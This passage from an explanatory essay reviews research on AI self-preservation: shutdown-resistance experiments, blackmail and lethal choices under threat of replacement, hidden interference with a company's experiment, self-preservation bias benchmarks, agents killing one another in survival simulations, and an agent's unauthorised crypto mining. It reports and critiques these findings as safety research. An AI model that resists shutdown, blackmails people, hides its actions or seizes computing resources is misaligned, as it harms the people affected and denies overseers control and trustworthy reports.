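Hibbard's condition about vulnerability corresponds roughly to the fourth level, and estimating the value of more computing power requires something like the fifth. According to the paper, leading models are reliable at the first level and only beginning to reach the second, but this assessment is based on studies from 2024.

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 14,381 questions about several kinds of awareness. In one question, the model must choose which plan for persuading someone it could actually carry out: replying thoughtfully to messages or relying on charm and beauty. In another, it must judge whether its answer is likely to be used in an evaluation. Overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100.

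Li and colleagues also gave 36 people a shorter version. The best model scored 66.8 on it, about the same as a group of engineers, but the median model scored only 57.9. Most models did much worse than people at judging their own thinking and knowledge. The median model beat people at only one skill, recognising whether it was in training, testing or real use. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so later ones may do better.

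In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded the quality of 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rate self-preservation "weakly plausible" and situational awareness, which includes self-knowledge, "weakly implausible". These labels describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not probabilities. More generous scoring could change the rating for situational awareness to "weakly plausible". Situational awareness is hard to assess because a model can answer questions about itself by repeating memorised facts about AI systems, without applying those facts when it acts.

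In most shutdown experiments, researchers avoid this difficulty by telling the model the important fact. A model that has just read "your machine will shut down" only has to connect that message with its task, and needs no earlier knowledge of servers or power supplies. So the experiments can show whether a model behaves differently when researchers change what they tell it about its future, but they reveal little about what models know unprompted.

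### A shutdown warning in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an independent lab, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a run as resistance if the model answered later problems anyway. The researchers ran 1,000 trials per condition, according to BlueDot Impact, which published a smaller replication.

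According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when they had no instruction to accept it. When the user's message asked them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent only with an instruction that shutdown had priority over literally everything else.

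*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* gives a very different figure for Grok 4, about 90 per cent even with strong instructions. The position of the instruction may explain the gap. BlueDot Impact notes that Palisade found more resistance when the request to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. That is worrying in itself, because an operator would naturally put such a rule in the system prompt.

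Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, suspected that the models simply couldn't tell which instruction mattered more. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs per version. They counted the model as compliant only if it immediately took the step that triggered the shutdown, a stricter measure than Palisade's.

| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
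| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown has priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the task is finished | 100% |

Some of the non-compliance was harmless, such as trying to hand in answers early. The clarified instructions also removed all resistance from o3 and o4-mini. BlueDot Impact's replication ran o4-mini 100 times per condition. The model resisted in about 15 per cent of runs with Palisade's wording, compared with 23 per cent in the original experiment, and in none with the clarified wording. Zero in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

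Unclear instructions therefore explain most of the resistance in this experiment, at least for these models. They explain why a model put the maths first, but not why it treated the shutdown as a problem. For that, the model also had to see that it couldn't finish once the machine was off. A model can see that staying on would help and still give priority to a clear instruction, much as the machine in the worked example left its shield off when its utility function penalised shields.

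The last row of the table fits Omohundro's argument fairly well. A model that cares only about finishing its maths has no reason to resist shutdown once it has finished, just as a robot that cares only about this afternoon's game has none after the game. A model with a general drive to survive would have resisted then too, unless its preference for following instructions was stronger.

One of Palisade's own variations is closer to a test of Hibbard's condition. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that models resisted more often when the researchers told them they would never run again. Running again later wouldn't help a model solve its current maths problems, so the goal of finishing the task doesn't explain the increase. The models may have been pursuing some longer-term aim, or the more dramatic wording may have evoked fiction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's warning that the model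 would be wiped, however, didn't increase resistance once the instructions were clear.

These models may not have believed the warnings. In 89 per cent of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite an instruction to allow shutdown, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle. A model with accurate information about itself would also have had less reason to resist shutdown than the wording suggested. In BlueDot Impact's replication, the machine to be shut down was an isolated test environment, while o4-mini ran on OpenAI's servers, so the shutdown would have ended the task without changing the model.

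### Blackmail under threat of replacement

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested 16 models from several companies. Each model had an ordinary business task and access to a fictional firm's email, where it could learn that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. The Decoder reports blackmail rates of 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4, 95 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

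In these runs the model faced both the threat of replacement and a conflict between its goal and the company's plans. Many models still chose blackmail when Anthropic removed the conflict. In that version, the company wanted the new model only because it performed better, and the emails stated that the new model had the same goals.

This result fits poorly with the instrumental explanation. If a model expects to achieve 100 units of its goal and a better successor with the same goal would achieve 110, the model achieves 10 fewer units by staying on. If it expects nothing from a successor with a different goal, resistance makes sense only when it puts the chance that the successor shares its goal below about 91 per cent. Some models did argue this way, writing that they couldn't trust the description of the new model. Omohundro had predicted similar distrust between copies of his robot. Other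 models claimed that self-preservation was important or that the executive's affair justified the threat, and neither argument depends on comparing what the model and its successor would achieve.

In a more extreme scenario, the models could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Fortune (2025) reports that most did so when they faced both replacement and a conflict of goals, although Anthropic called the set-up "extremely contrived". Lawfare reports that only Claude Sonnet 3.7 always accepted its replacement, and argues that the other models' behaviour is best understood through the threat and the incentives it creates, whether or not they have real intentions. That is a reasonable way to predict what a model will do in this scenario, but a model imitating a threatened character would behave in much the same way.

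The wording of the prompt mattered here too. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thezvi quotes Wyatt Walls, whose test suggested that the self-preservation depended on one line in the system prompt about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. Such a line connects staying on with getting results, and the instrumental argument depends on that connection. It also strongly hints at what kind of scenario the model is in. Walls thought this sensitivity to wording was itself a concern, because many real prompts will be badly written.

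### Stories about AI

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered whether the Claude 4 models had behaved this way because Anthropic's safety training had accidentally encouraged it, because other training had produced it as a side effect, or because the safety training had left a gap. They favour the last explanation. Nearly all of the safety training had used ordinary chats, without the tools an agent uses. They think that in the email scenario the model relied on what it had learned from its initial training on text, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and did what AIs do in such stories.

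Two of their experiments support this. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude. The name changes nothing about the task, so a model that was only calculating how to achieve its goal should have behaved the same under either name. In the other, the researchers trained a model on documents about how Claude should behave and invented stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

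This is good evidence that what a model has read about AIs affects what it does, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the original behaviour, because good examples could improve a model's conduct regardless of what had made it behave badly.

An experiment by Kutasov and colleagues suggests that training can change how a model responds to shutdown without removing its understanding of the situation. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Harmful behaviour across three test scenarios fell from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. Before the training, models that chose blackmail typically reasoned that decommissioning would stop them from serving their goal. This reasoning is at the fourth level in *The Reasoning Trap*, even if the emails supplied the facts. After the training, a model still listed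 blackmail as a way to stop the shutdown, but rejected it as a betrayal of its principles and decided to comply.

This is close to Hibbard's remedy of making harmful actions lower the agent's utility. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal why it acts, though, so the two may be less alike than they appear.

The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. The score is weaker evidence of good behavior for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had trained both on similar scenarios. In situations very different from those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

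In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models. In one simulation, an AI agent works at an AI company that is about to remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states, and the agent has already objected. They ran the simulation 20 times with each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the company's experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Several other models often intervened but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 intervened in only 2.

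The agent's stated reason was the welfare of AI models, and nobody in this simulation was threatening to switch it off, so the result shows that a model may resist its operators for reasons other than its own survival. The rates are rough, and with 20 runs, Gemini's true rate of hidden interference could be anywhere from about 34 to 74 per cent. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its runs that the situation might be a test. Lynch and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank models because they had searched for scenarios that produced failures, partly by trying them on Gemini.

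### Changing only the model's role

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to detect self-preservation without relying on what models say about it. They showed each model the test scores of two AI systems, one already in use and a slightly better candidate to replace it, and asked whether to switch. Each model answered twice, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of the candidate. They counted a case as self-preservation if the model recommended keeping the old system when in that system's role, but switching when in the candidate's role. They tested 23 models on 1,000 such scenarios.

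| Model | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, with extended reasoning | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, without extended reasoning | 76.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without extended reasoning | 77.7% |

Migliarini and colleagues treat zero as the rate for a rational agent. A model that tossed a coin for every answer would score 25 per cent, so the lower rates should be interpreted with caution. The high rates are clearly not noise, because models very rarely showed the opposite pattern of choosing against themselves in both roles. The models also argued differently depending on their role, raising switching costs that the prompt had not mentioned when they were the system in use and dismissing the same costs when they were the candidate to replace it.

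But a model that argued for whichever side it had been assigned would score 100 per cent without any concern for survival. The effect of reasoning points towards this explanation. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8 per cent with little reasoning to 37.9 per cent with a lot, whereas more reasoning should preserve or strengthen a bias that came from working out that survival serves some goal.

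The bias also fell when the prompt described the successor as a continuation of the same model, and rose when it described a competitor. This fits Bostrom's account, since an agent has less reason to resist replacement if its successor will pursue the same goals. Loyalty to one's own side could also explain it. In either case, what the model reads about its identity affects its choice, but only Bostrom's explanation involves a prediction about future results.

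Training can also strengthen a model's tendency toward self-preservation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compares two sets of training examples. Both contain recommendations to keep an AI system running and mention practical losses from replacing it, such as unfinished work. In one set, the AI also describes its own continued operation as something that matters. Training on that set produced the strongest self-preservation in later conversations about shutdown and replacement. In one of these conversations, a help-desk assistant argued for its own continuation but did not refuse to cooperate or deceive anyone.

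The practical losses were the same in both sets, so the first-person stake seems to have had an effect of its own. This is evidence that a model's picture of itself can influence its behaviour. But the examples taught the model to value its own continuation directly, so the result is not evidence that it derived self-protection from another goal.

Models sometimes also protect other models. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research on this "peer preservation". The researchers suggest it may come from patterns in human writing about protecting loved ones and strangers, and they also consider a general aversion to harming other agents as a possible cause. Saving another model doesn't by itself help a model finish its own task, though an agent could have an instrumental reason to protect an ally.

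### A habit of finishing tasks

Palisade's researchers suggest that training may be partly responsible for models resisting shutdown. Developers reward models for correct final answers to maths and programming problems, which may teach the models to work around obstacles even when that means ignoring an instruction. If so, a model could resist shutdown without considering what shutdown is, because removing obstacles has usually led to reward.

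Other kinds of training can matter too. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 questionnaire study by Perez and colleagues, in which models with more training from human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. That training rewards answers that people like rather than finished tasks. The study measured what models wrote about shutdown, which may differ from what they do.

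Kutasov and colleagues argue that training was not the main cause of the blackmail, partly on the grounds that their models' behaviour kept improving during further reinforcement learning. But they used training environments aimed at preventing harm, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when developers reward a model thousands of times for solving programming problems.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda's test with a shutdown after the task doesn't separate a habit of finishing tasks from a calculation about shutdown, because neither would lead to resistance once the work was done. A better comparison would keep the maths problems but replace the shutdown with another obstacle. For example, researchers could warn the model that the next request will lock the answer file but leave the model running. If models interfered with the lock as often as with the shutdown, a habit of removing obstacles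 would be enough to explain both. Researchers could then vary how many problems are left when the shutdown is due. If a model was calculating and valued each answer, it should resist more with nine problems left than with one.

The experiment would also have to make the order of priorities equally clear in both cases. Otherwise a difference might come from the instructions.

### Energy and computing power

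Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language model agents in a simulated world on a 30 × 30 grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1, and a food source supplies 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt describes these rules but gives the agents no goal.

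In the harshest version, two agents start side by side with 20 units each and there is no food. Masumori and Ikegami also tried adding one sentence to the prompt telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack | With the "game" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% |
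| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. All the rates are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. GPT-4o therefore probably attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a gap this large would still occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

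Masumori and Ikegami see "genuine survival instincts" in these results, and take GPT-4o's restraint in the game as a sign that its earlier attacks were serious. But one would also expect attacks to drop if the model was imitating a character and the new sentence changed the genre. The prompt helps to set the scene by mentioning dying and killing and having the agent describe its thoughts and feelings. Masumori and Ikegami themselves trace the behaviour to survival reasoning in the human texts that models learn from.

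The agents had no task, so their survival could not be a means to completing one. Their predictions included their own death and their need for energy, so they met Hibbard's conditions in a simple way. But his argument also needs a utility function that defines what the energy is for, and here each model had to supply that purpose itself. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models had the same information as GPT-4o but attacked nobody.

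Another version included a task, fetching treasure from the north of the grid. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the path crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly, compliance fell from 100 to 33 per cent for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models put survival before the task. However, the models that entered the poison advanced only about 7 steps on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, so they probably died before they reached the treasure. If so, even a model that cared only about the treasure had no reason to enter the poison. A fairer test would let the agent reach the treasure and die afterwards, because an agent that protects itself only to finish its task would then go, while one that values survival for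 its own sake might refuse.

The best-known case of a model taking resources outside simulations involves ROME, an agent built by researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training system, in which the agent learns by reinforcement while acting in isolated computer environments. During training, ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency. The developers reported that this happened "without any explicit instruction", according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) adds that the agent diverted processors from its own training, and that the researchers first mistook the activity for an ordinary security breach.

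Unlike the coding agents that edited themselves on request, ROME did something nobody had asked for. The chess robot's reason for getting money would apply to ROME only if it predicted that it could spend the proceeds on something that helped with its tasks. Hibbard's version of the argument would require ROME to predict that more computing power would improve its results, yet mining uses computing power that could have gone to its work.

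A simpler possibility is that ROME's mining served no plan. An agent trained by reinforcement learning tries many actions, and some of them will be strange. The developers could test for a plan by changing the agent's horizon, as with the second processor in the worked example. If ROME kept mining when each task ended too soon for it to spend what it earned, the mining was not a means of finishing the task.
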